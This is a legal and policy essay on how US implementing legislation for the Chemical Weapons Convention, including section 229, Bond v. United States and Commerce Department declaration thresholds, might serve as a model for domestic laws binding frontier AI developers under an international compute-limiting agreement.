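# The Chemical Weapons Convention's domestic laws as a model for binding private AI companies

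## How a treaty between states comes to bind a private company

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an arms control treaty that bans chemical weapons. It has been in force since 29 April 1997 and has 193 parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN member states outside it. The treaty binds only governments, but most of the activity it controls takes place in private chemical plants. Each party therefore has to pass a domestic law, called implementing legislation, that turns its treaty duties into duties for the people and companies on its territory. The American law is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (the 1998 Act).

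Some researchers who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence now point to these laws as a model, because the most capable AI systems also come from private companies. Judging whether the model fits first requires understanding what the chemical treaty requires of states and how states apply those requirements to companies.

### What the Convention bans, and why inspectors visit ordinary plants

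*CWC Text Excerpts*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, reproduces the Convention's main articles. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. Parties must also destroy the chemical weapons and weapons factories they already have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons in war, so states could still make and store them. By July 2023 the parties to the Convention had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared.

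The Convention's definition of a chemical weapon creates a harder task than destroying arsenals. Article II covers any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. The same substance can therefore be a weapon or a raw material, depending on why someone has it and how much they have. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and also an ingredient of mustard agent. Manufacturers now use phosgene, the most lethal gas of the First World War, to make pesticides and medicines.

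A government that opened only its military depots to inspectors would prove little, since a civilian plant could still be supplying an army. Article VI therefore requires parties to submit certain chemicals, and the plants that handle them, to international checks in return for keeping the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the checks. The Convention created it, and every party is a member with one vote in its annual conference. A council of 41 elected members supervises compliance, and a Technical Secretariat sends the inspectors. The Secretariat must avoid undue intrusion into legitimate chemical business and protect the confidential information it comes across.

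Verification makes a treaty much longer. *Legal aspects of implementing a global chemical weapons convention under domestic laws*, a conference paper from Argonne National Laboratory that predates the final treaty, compares page counts. The Geneva Protocol took one page. A draft convention that the United States put forward in 1984 ran to about thirty, and the negotiators' later working text passed a hundred and was still incomplete. The vast majority of that working text was about verification and the agency that would do it. The paper argues that verification changes what an arms control treaty is. Unlike a mutual declaration of self-interest, rules about entering factories have to fit into the existing law of every country that accepts them.

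The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, to decide which plants deserve attention. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the criteria in *Fundamental Provisions* as toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial utility. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with few or no uses outside weapons, such as sulfur mustard and the nerve agents. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, have legitimate small-scale uses. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in bulk. The controls loosen from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3, and even lighter rules cover plants that make large amounts of many unlisted organic chemicals. The schedules determine where inspectors look, but the ban is broader. A party that used chlorine as a weapon would violate the Convention even though chlorine is on none of the schedules.

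Two kinds of inspection matter most to companies. A routine inspection checks that a declared site's declarations are accurate, and requires no suspicion of a violation. In a challenge inspection, one party to the Convention alleges that another is violating it and asks the OPCW to inspect a particular site, declared or not. The Indian government's stated reasons for its own implementing law, available in the legal database Indian Kanoon, describe such inspections as coming "at short notice on any facility or location". A company that handles scheduled chemicals can plan for routine inspections, but a challenge inspection could in principle reach a company that has never handled them. This is a large part of why US law requires a different kind of warrant for challenge inspections.

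### Why the treaty alone does not oblige a company to do anything

Under US law, a self-executing treaty provision has the same rank as a federal statute, and courts can apply it directly. A non-self-executing provision binds the United States toward other countries, but American courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a law implementing it, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains.

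The Convention belongs to the second class. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014), a criminal case under the 1998 Act. Drawing on a 1994 legal commentary on the treaty, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Convention creates obligations only for states and "does not by itself give rise to domestically enforceable federal law". *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States* (2013), a guest post on the law blog Opinio Juris by a legal scholar who had filed a brief in the case, cites the wording of Article VII. Each party promises that it "shall" adopt the necessary measures, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". A promise to legislate later would make little sense if the treaty were already domestic law.

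If a private plant in Louisiana had turned away OPCW inspectors in the summer of 1997, the United States would have broken its promise to give them access, but the company would not have violated the Convention, which placed no duties on it. No American court could have ordered the company to admit the inspectors based on the treaty alone.

Article VII of the Convention addresses this problem for every party, whatever its domestic doctrine about treaties. Each party must prohibit people and companies anywhere on its territory from doing what the Convention forbids states to do, and must back the prohibition with criminal penalties. It must also extend its criminal law to its citizens' conduct abroad. This last requirement applies only to natural persons, so a state can satisfy it without covering what its companies do overseas. Each party must also give the others legal assistance and inform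 the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

Each party must also designate or create a National Authority, the office through which it deals with the OPCW and with other parties. The Convention specifies almost nothing about the office's form. According to the OPCW, one or two officials inside a ministry can be enough for a country with little chemical industry, while a country with a large one may want a separate agency. Formally, the requirement is easy to meet. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 192 of the 193 parties had met it by the end of July 2025.

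The duty that companies notice most, reporting to their government, follows from Article VI, which requires each government to file yearly declarations about relevant chemicals and plants and to let inspectors in. Article VII does not explicitly mention company reports, but a government cannot make its declarations without information from its companies, so the "necessary measures" that Article VII requires have to include a power to compel reports. In a checklist for legislators, the OPCW states that national law must require people and companies to give the National Authority the information it needs for its declarations. India also gave practical reasons for legislating, namely that officials would have to collect data continuously, and to a deadline, from industrial units all over the country.

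Implementing legislation must therefore punish weapons work and also require lawful businesses to submit reports and admit inspectors. The 1998 Act's prohibitions went into title 18 of the US Code, which covers federal crimes, and its rules on declarations and inspections went into title 22, which covers foreign relations.

### From signature to regulations: the American timeline

- 13 January 1993: the Convention opens for signature in Paris, and the United States signs.
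- April 1997: the Senate gives its consent and the President ratifies. The Convention enters into force on 29 April.
- 21 October 1998: the 1998 Act becomes law.
- 25 June 1999: President Bill Clinton signs Executive Order 13128, which assigns the work to particular departments.
- 21 July 1999: the Commerce Department proposes regulations for industry. An interim version follows on 30 December.

Because of the gaps between these dates, the United States missed its first deadline for reporting on industry. Article VI gives a new party thirty days to make its first industry declaration, so the American one was due at the end of May 1997. Two years later it still did not exist. *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation*, a 1999 news report from the Arms Control Association, says the United States was in violation of the treaty for that whole time because it had no National Authority to prepare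 the declaration. Even after the Act passed, the State and Commerce departments spent about six months fighting over who would do what. Meanwhile, the United States had destroyed more of its chemical weapons than any other party, but it could not carry out the part of the Convention that depended on private firms because no official had the power to ask them for information.

The United States divided the work of implementing the convention among several departments. Congress had already chosen the State Department as the National Authority, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, and directed it to work with an interagency group that included Commerce, Defense, Energy and the Attorney General. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 13128* (1999) gave Commerce most of the direct dealings with industry. Commerce would write the reporting rules, subject to the State Department's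 approval, and would obtain and carry out the warrants for inspections at the plants those rules covered. The FBI would handle possible crimes.

The treaty's requirements reached individual plants only when the U.S. Department of Commerce issued regulations. The preamble to the department's proposed rule, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, traces its authority through the order to the 1998 Act, which lets the United States require declarations from private firms and access to their sites. A company that ignores the rules violates American law and answers to American officials and courts, and the OPCW has no power to punish it.

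### Why the precedent comes up for AI

An agreement between states about AI would have the same gap. The firms that matter most are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, and the total is called its training compute. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the total was about 4 × 10²⁴, or four trillion trillion operations. Training produces a set of numbers called model weights. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of these, and anyone who copies them has the model.

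Private companies train frontier AI models and hold the weights. If a government promised other governments that no one on its territory would train a model above some size, it could keep that promise only if it could enforce the limit on companies it does not manage. In one respect, governments would depend on companies more than they did with chemical weapons, because companies already hold much of what an AI agreement would restrict. The chemical arsenals of 1997 belonged to states, which could start destroying them without any company's permission. Private plants mattered mainly because they might produce new weapons.

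Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for law, partly because a company can withdraw them. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026), an opinion article, cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for handling catastrophic risks. The policy used to commit Anthropic to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures, but version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped that commitment. Anthropic said that a pause by one developer does little good while its competitors carry on, which is an argument for rules that bind all of them.

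Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, have drafted an agreement of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit training compute and verify compliance. The researchers cite the 1998 Act as a precedent for the domestic laws that such an agreement would need, and concede that the political will to adopt one does not yet exist.

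As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on AI development exists. Sofi points out that even the OPCW, which has a treaty and inspectors, cannot make an AI company submit its models' safety evaluations for outside review.

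## The power to prohibit: criminal law and Bond v. United States

Congress banned chemical weapons in section 229 of title 18. The ban applies to everyone in the country, including people who have never handled a scheduled chemical, and its punishments are far heavier than those for breaking the reporting and inspection rules. It also raised the question of how much criminal law Congress can take over from the states on the basis of a treaty. A ban on certain AI models would raise that question again.

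### What section 229 forbids

The United States Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) chapter makes it a crime to knowingly make, acquire, transfer, keep, own or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. Assisting, attempting and conspiring are crimes too. The word "person" includes companies, institutions and US states. The ban applies to what American nationals do abroad and to attacks abroad on American nationals or US government property.

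An offender faces a fine, prison for "any term of years", or both. If someone dies, the sentence is life imprisonment or death. A convicted offender also forfeits property used in the crime. The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop the conduct while it is still in preparation. After a hearing, the President can suspend or revoke a company's right to export goods and technology, which could matter more to the company than any of these fines.

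Like the Convention, the Act defines a chemical weapon by the holder's purpose and by whether the chemical's type and quantity fit that purpose. A substance counts as toxic if its action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The Act permits a broad range of purposes, including any peaceful activity, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and executions, as a form of law enforcement.

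A definition like this still applies when someone invents a new poison. An agent that is not on the treaty's schedules may escape routine checks, but it is still a weapon if its maker has no permitted purpose for it. In 1998 the law professor Ronald Rotunda warned in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that Russia was developing nerve agents from common industrial chemicals that were on none of the schedules. His conclusion that the ban did not reach them was only half right.

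The requirement about type and quantity lets courts check a suspect's story against the chemicals he had. A jeweller might have a use for a little potassium cyanide, but the defendant in one of the few prosecutions under section 229 had enough to kill 450 people.

The drawback is that the definition is broad. Bleach, vinegar and stain remover can all harm some living thing, so only their owners' intentions keep them from counting as chemical weapons.

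### Carol Anne Bond's case

Bond was a microbiologist in Lansdale, Pennsylvania. In 2006 she found out that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant and that the father was Bond's husband. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, she stole an arsenic compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and bought potassium dichromate, a photo-printing chemical, on Amazon. Over the following months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. Both substances can kill in high doses, but Bond hoped to give Haynes a rash.

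The powders were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them all but once, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. She called the local police repeatedly, but they took no action other than eventually telling her to call the post office. Postal inspectors installed cameras, which filmed Bond stealing mail and putting potassium dichromate in the muffler of Haynes's car.

Federal prosecutors charged Bond with two counts of mail theft and two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison. An appeals court ruled that a private individual could not argue that a federal law invaded the states' powers. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2011 and sent the case back. The appeals court then upheld her conviction, and in 2013 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case again.

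Bond argued that section 229 did not cover what she had done and that, if it did, Congress had no power to pass it. Congress has no general authority to punish crime, so every federal criminal law must rest on a power listed in the Constitution. That power is usually the one to regulate commerce among the states, but the government had disavowed that argument in the trial court, so its case depended on the power to make treaties.

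### How the majority avoided the constitutional question

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of the nine justices, decided the case without ruling on the treaty power. Courts normally avoid a constitutional question if they can settle a case on other grounds, and Roberts found such grounds in the wording of the Act.

His argument starts from the presumption that Congress has left the punishment of local crime to the states, which traditionally handle it, unless a statute clearly indicates otherwise. In *United States v. Bass* (1971), the Court had required proof of a link to interstate commerce before applying a federal gun law to a felon who possessed a firearm. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), it had refused to apply a federal arson law to a private home.

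Such a presumption helps only if the statute is ambiguous, and section 229 does not look ambiguous. Roberts found the ambiguity in a combination of facts: the definition was improbably broad for something called a "chemical weapon", reading it literally had serious consequences, and a treaty about warfare and terrorism gave no apparent reason to do so. He argued that in ordinary English, both the substance and the circumstances determine whether something is a chemical weapon, and that nobody would describe spreading chemicals on a doorknob in a feud as combat. On the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be a federal felon, and the Act would become a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime".

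Roberts concluded that a broad definition was not a clear statement that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes. Pennsylvania already had laws against assault, reckless endangerment and harassment that would likely cover Bond's conduct. The federal government could still prosecute assassination, terrorism and "acts with the potential to cause mass suffering".

All nine justices agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand, but three of them rejected this reasoning. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the Act supplies its own definition and that Bond's conduct plainly fits it. In his view, a word's ordinary meaning can help resolve an ambiguous definition but cannot make a clear one ambiguous. He also complained that the majority had made the law "broad and unintelligible", because people who handle chemicals would now have to weigh all the circumstances to find out whether they were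 committing a felony.

Scalia's reading fits the statute's text better than the majority's. The majority's reading makes more sense as a way to avoid reconsidering an old precedent.

### Can a treaty widen Congress's powers?

That precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Congress had passed a law to protect migratory birds, and lower federal courts had struck it down because wild game was a matter for the states. In 1916 the United States made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that migrated between the United States and Canada, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law, and lost.

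The argument for the new law has four premises:

1. The Constitution gives the federal government the power to make treaties.
2. Treaties may deal with subjects on which Congress could not otherwise legislate.
3. Congress may pass any law that is "necessary and proper" for carrying federal powers into execution.
4. A law that implements a treaty carries the treaty power into execution.

Congress can therefore implement a valid treaty even on a subject that would otherwise belong to the states. Only the second and fourth premises are seriously disputed.

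Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes spent most of his opinion in *Holland* on what treaties may cover. He reasoned that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states only the powers that the Constitution does not delegate to the federal government, and the treaty power is delegated. Protecting the migratory birds also required cooperation between two countries, which a state could not arrange.

In *Bond*, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that treaties may regulate only dealings with other nations, citing dictionaries, early treaties and the debates over ratifying the Constitution. Justice Samuel Alito applied a similar limit to the case. He thought the core of the Convention was valid because controlling real chemical weapons is a matter of great international concern. But if the treaty also obliged the United States to punish conduct like Bond's, he thought that obligation exceeded the treaty power.

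Vázquez (2008), in *Missouri v. Holland's Second Holding*, defends the broader view with an example that predates the Constitution. A 1786 treaty guaranteed Prussians in America freedom of conscience and a decent burial. These were local matters, but they became proper subjects for a treaty because Prussia promised Americans the same. Vázquez accepts that a treaty must concern something of international interest, but doubts that a modern court would ever strike one down for failing that test.

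Holmes gave one sentence to the fourth premise, that implementing a treaty executes the treaty power: if the treaty is valid, "there can be no dispute about the validity of ...". *Executing the Treaty Power* (Rosenkranz 2005) calls this the most important sentence in the constitutional law of foreign affairs and says it is wrong. Scalia, joined by Thomas, took the same position in *Bond*. On this view, the Constitution grants a power "to make Treaties", and a treaty is already made by the time Congress implements it. Congress can therefore pay negotiators, or spies to watch the other side's deliberations, but the treaty gives it no new power to legislate at home. Otherwise, Scalia argued, Congress would be "only one treaty away" from a general power over crime and everything else. For example, the President and the Senate could make a treaty about guns near schools, and Congress could then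 use it to revive a ban the Court struck down in 1995.

Ramsey (2015), in *Congress's Limited Power to Enforce Treaties*, answers that making treaties is tied to keeping them, since a country known for breaking its promises will struggle to find partners for new ones. Under the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, states ignored treaties and the central government could not stop them. The people who replaced that system probably did not mean to allow treaties that nobody at the national level could enforce. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve each treaty, and, as the law professor Eric Posner pointed out in response to Scalia's example, countries have no reason to sign treaties about each other's purely internal affairs.

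Some defenders of *Holland* would still narrow it. Vázquez would let Congress enforce binding treaty obligations but not vague aspirations, because the Senate can easily approve a treaty full of aspirations, which Congress could then use to justify almost any law. Ramsey would have judges decide independently what a treaty requires and whether federal enforcement is needed. Under that test, section 229 was unconstitutional as applied to Bond because Pennsylvania's own laws were enough to meet the United States' treaty obligations.

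An agreement to restrict dangerous AI training would probably fall within the limits on the treaty power that Thomas and Alito proposed. If countries will restrain their own developers only when their rivals do the same, the subject is international, much as the migratory birds in Missouri v. Holland were. Scalia's theory is a bigger threat because under it a treaty would give Congress no additional power to legislate, however international the subject.

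### What Bond left undecided

The Court neither endorsed nor overruled *Holland*, so it still binds lower courts. According to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, only three justices would have enforced limits on the subjects of treaties, and only two accepted the narrow reading of Congress's power to implement them. *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power* (Warshawsky, 2024) counts only five majority opinions and one dissent citing *Holland* since the turn of the century, compared with at least a thousand law review articles. A government that relied on *Holland* today would be using a rule that courts have hardly tested.

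It is also unclear how far section 229 reaches. The legal scholars Golove and Lederman read the majority's exception for assassination, terrorism and potential mass suffering as covering offences that take place entirely within one state and involve no foreigners. No one knows how much harm an ordinary poisoner would have to threaten before the Act applied.

### Does Congress need a treaty to bind AI companies?

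Congress almost certainly would not need a treaty to limit how large frontier developers train AI models, because it could do so under the commerce power. These developers sell their models across state and national borders, buy chips made abroad and run data centers in several states, and training a model to sell is economic activity.

The history of drug law suggests how far the commerce power extends. Rosenkranz notes that while *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a medical marijuana case, was before the Court, a supporting brief proposed an international narcotics treaty as a backup in case the commerce power fell short. The backup proved unnecessary when the Court held that Congress could ban even marijuana that patients grew for their own use, because home-grown supplies, taken together, affect the national market.

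The commerce power would matter even more if the AI agreement were not a formal treaty. Presidents often make international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote, either on their own authority or with the approval of ordinary majorities in Congress. Vázquez defends *Holland* but considers it a weak claim that the case covers such agreements. A law implementing one would need to rest on Congress's other powers.

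In light of *Bond*, an AI implementing act (a domestic law that binds companies to an international AI agreement) should name the commerce power as a basis and explain how the banned activity affects the national market. Government lawyers should then not give up that argument in the trial court. Neither the commerce power nor the treaty power would resolve free speech objections, because a treaty cannot release Congress from the Bill of Rights.

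### A lone researcher on rented chips

Suppose an agreement bans training above some amount of compute, and a researcher in Ohio exceeds the limit on rented chips, alone, with no plan to sell the model. This case only weakly resembles the private, local conduct that got Bond's conviction reversed. Renting chips from a cloud company is a commercial transaction, usually across state lines, and after *Raich* even a researcher who owned the chips would have trouble showing that the activity was beyond Congress's power. The ban also wouldn't take over a traditional job of the states, as a federal law on poisoning does. If the limit applied only to models that could cause mass harm, the case would also be close to the category that Roberts left to federal prosecutors.

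The result could change if Congress wrote the ban as broadly as it wrote section 229. If the law banned possession of any AI model that can cause harm, and a jilted spouse adapted a small model to send abusive messages, a court would probably narrow the law as the Supreme Court narrowed section 229 in *Bond*. To cover the researcher reliably, the act should say explicitly that it applies to individuals, non-commercial work and conduct within a single state.

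Rented chips also raise a problem of location that chemicals mostly do not. Section 229 covers conduct in the United States and by Americans abroad. A researcher in Ohio can run a training job on chips in Norway, and a foreigner in Norway can use chips in Ohio, so an AI act would have to define where training takes place.

The other is knowledge, because section 229 punishes only people who act "knowingly". The researcher would normally know how much compute the whole run used. But if the work were split among three cloud companies, each would see only its own share, and none would be knowingly assisting a crime. The researcher could be punished once someone discovered the run, but the ban would do little to help anyone discover it. Rotunda raised the same doubt about chemical weapons in a terrorist's garage.

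### A model with no single purpose

The Convention's definition would work badly if copied into an AI law. With "AI model" in place of "toxic chemical", the law would ban any model capable of serious harm unless its developer intended it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fitted that purpose.

A ban on AI models defined by capability would cover nearly all general-purpose models, because a model that can help with chemistry or programming can also help someone do harm with them. An exemption for permitted purposes would then release nearly all of them, since a frontier developer can truthfully say that it intends its model for research, medicine, business and education. The ban would catch only developers who admitted to a forbidden aim or left evidence of one.

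The quantity of a chemical can help show that its stated purpose is false, because a tonne of nerve agent is far more than any laboratory needs. AI models offer no such clue, because the same set of weights can serve both a hospital and a criminal, and copying it costs almost nothing. Training compute is the nearest equivalent to quantity, but more of it tends to make a model better at good and bad tasks alike, so a large amount is weak evidence of what the developer intended.

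A purpose test also fails to address one of the main reasons for wanting an AI agreement. Some advocates fear that a well-intentioned developer will build a system that nobody can control. Section 229 makes guilt depend on what a person intends to do with a toxic chemical, so a similar AI law would not cover that developer.

A ban on frontier training would therefore work better if it set a measurable limit, such as an amount of training compute, and considered purpose only in narrow exceptions, such as one for approved safety research. A numerical limit would also address Scalia's complaint about fair notice. Unlike the chemical definition, which contains no number, the limit would need regular revision because better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute.

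A purpose test would still be useful for a separate crime of deliberate misuse. Section 229 treats a device as a weapon if it was "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. A similar provision could cover a model of any size that someone has deliberately trained to help make nerve agents.

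## What companies must declare, and where the thresholds fall

Section 229 punishes people who make chemical weapons. To help officials find those people, the 1998 Act relies mainly on annual declarations, in which companies report what they did with certain chemicals and what they plan to do next.

### From a plant's records to The Hague

The Act directs the State Department to ensure that regulations cover everyone in the United States who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a chemical subject to the Convention, or proposes to. Producing a chemical means making it by a reaction. Processing means changing it physically, for example by purifying it, and consuming means converting it into another chemical. Anyone covered must keep records, let officials see them and file reports. Congress limited the reports to the minimum that the OPCW needs.

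Companies file with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 713* sets out the procedure:

1. For each plant on a site, the company adds up how much of each chemical the plant produced, processed and consumed during the year. It compares each of the three totals separately with a threshold.
2. If any total exceeded the threshold in any of the past three years, the company files a declaration of past activities by 28 February.
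3. If the company expects to exceed a threshold next year, it files a forecast by 3 September. If its plans later grow by 20% or more, it has to report the change at least 15 days before the extra work begins.
4. If the company finds that the chemicals, quantities or uses differ from what it declared, it has 15 days to amend the declaration.

The United States compiles its national declaration in the first 90 days of the year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The State Department, as National Authority, sends it to the OPCW in The Hague. Companies must keep the supporting records for five years so that inspectors can check old declarations against them.

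The OPCW receives declarations for individual plant sites. Trading companies and undeclared plants also report their imports and exports, but the government passes those reports on only as part of national totals. The OPCW can still compare the American total for exports to Germany with the German total for imports from the United States. When a company files something the rules did not require, the bureau returns it and keeps no copy, to protect the company's confidential information.

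A company must notify the bureau at least 45 days before almost any import or export of a Schedule 1 chemical, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Part 710* (2006).

### The tonnage thresholds

Most categories have two thresholds. A company that exceeds the lower one must file a declaration, and a company that exceeds the higher one is also subject to routine OPCW inspections. The figures below are amounts per calendar year.

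| Chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | 100 grams produced | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2: amiton, and the toxic gas PFIB | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes produced | 200 tonnes produced |
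| Any one unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes produced at one plant | 200 tonnes of all unlisted organic chemicals at the site |
| All unlisted organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes produced at the site | 200 tonnes produced at the site |

The last two rows cover thousands of ordinary products that are not on any schedule. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, these declarations are meant to identify plants capable of making chemical agents or their ingredients. Companies declare a plant because of what its equipment could do, even if the plant has never handled anything dangerous.

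The rules allow some splitting of quantities across activities and plants. A plant that produces 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol and consumes 300 kilograms of it does not have to declare either amount, because neither exceeds a tonne. Three plants on the same site could each produce 900 kilograms without declaring any of it. This saves small users a lot of paperwork but leaves some production and use undeclared.

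### Mixtures, and the American exemptions

Companies often handle chemicals in mixtures, so a threshold also needs a rule about dilution. The Convention left the details to later guidelines, which were supposed to take account of how easily someone could recover the chemical from the mixture. Congress set its own limits without waiting for those guidelines. The 1998 Act exempts any substance with less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical from reporting and routine inspection. The percentage is measured by weight or by volume, whichever gives the lower figure.

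The OPCW's members agreed on their guidelines later. In 2000 they exempted mixtures from declaration if they contain 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or of a Schedule 2 ingredient such as thiodiglycol. In 2009 they set stricter limits for the three toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 (BZ, amiton and PFIB). Mixtures with 1% or less of these are exempt. Mixtures with above 1% and up to 10% are exempt only if the yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold.

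American practice matches the guidelines for the Schedule 2 ingredients, since Commerce's regulations count them only at concentrations of 30% or more. The two can differ for PFIB. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a plant that makes 130 kilograms of PFIB in an 8% mixture counts it as zero, and the guidelines would also exempt it. If the plant made two tonnes at that concentration, the guidelines would call for a declaration but the American rules would not.

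The gap is widest for Schedule 3. If a plant makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a product that is 70% triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical common in cosmetics, the product contains 700 tonnes of the chemical. That is more than three times the inspection threshold, but American law counts it as zero.

Arms control critics objected that the exemption kept American plants off a list they would have been on in other countries, and that other governments could use it to justify their own exemptions. The objection is sound by the Convention's own test of how easily someone could recover the chemical, because a chemical at 70% concentration is often not hard to purify.

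Because Congress wrote the percentages into the statute, the Commerce Department cannot tighten them to match the guidelines. Only Congress can.

### A plant with numbers

An imaginary site in Texas makes thiodiglycol for ink. In 2025 its main plant produced 6 tonnes and consumed 800 kilograms. A second plant diluted a purchased solution containing 3 tonnes of thiodiglycol at a concentration of 25%. The company exported 2 tonnes to Germany. None of these amounts was higher in earlier years.

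The company must declare the 6 tonnes by 28 February 2026. It leaves out the 800 kilograms because that is under a tonne, and the 3 tonnes in the solution count as zero because the concentration is below 30%. The exports exceed a tonne, so they go into the same declaration. Inspectors cannot make a routine visit because no amount exceeded 10 tonnes.

In May 2026, the company raises its planned production for the year to 12 tonnes to fill a large order. It must tell the bureau at least 15 days before the extra production starts, and the site is now over the inspection threshold. If production stops at the end of the year, the company must still file for 2027 and 2028, reporting zero production, because the test covers three years.

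The Act allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, since raised for inflation, for a company that willfully fails to file. The company can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers its ability to pay, its record and whether it had a compliance program. A knowing violation can also bring a criminal fine and up to a year in prison, which probably worries managers more than the civil penalty.

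The Act also requires agencies to coordinate and, "to the extent feasible", to avoid demanding reports that duplicate those required by another law, though that qualifier gives officials wide discretion.

### What would an AI company declare?

An AI company could declare its chips, its data centers, its training runs or the measured capabilities of its models. For choosing thresholds, California's law on frontier developers is a useful reference because it requires a yearly review of who is covered. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the review must consider: whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

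Chips and data centers do well on all three counts. A company knows how many chips it has, and the seller has records too. Declaring them would work much like declaring a plant that makes unlisted organic chemicals, because what matters in both cases is what the equipment could do. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. But a list of chips does not show whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

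The compute used in a training run is the closest match to chemical tonnage. Developers plan it in advance, so the chemical rules on forecasts and late changes would carry over easily. Verification is harder because outsiders need the company's records to confirm the total.

Capabilities are closest to what people worry about, but a developer can measure them only after at least some of the training. One proposed shortcut is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the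 later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems.

A model's loss can be a poor guide to its capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures, in which three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns has its own risks.

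Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. These measurements would be useful in a declaration but would make poor filing thresholds, because a company would need to do much of the measuring just to find out whether the law applied.

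### A training run below the line

California's law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 25,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and in practice a developer might get 40% of that. The cluster would then perform 25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run would use 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Under a 10²⁶ threshold, the developer would have nothing to declare unless the run continued into day 116.

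A model trained with less computation than California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could still be among the best in the world. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that level, including some that advanced the frontier. An AI implementing act that applied California's threshold to each model separately would miss most of a leading developer's releases. Applying it to developers, as California does, is safer because a single training run above the threshold brings the whole company under the law. A developer that always stayed below the threshold would still not be covered.

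The result also depends on what counts as training. If the developer in the example used another 3 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.08 × 10²⁶. A law that counted only pretraining would miss that total. The act should also add up compute by model, wherever the work takes place. Counting each data center separately, as the chemical rules count each plant, would let a developer split a run into pieces too small to declare.

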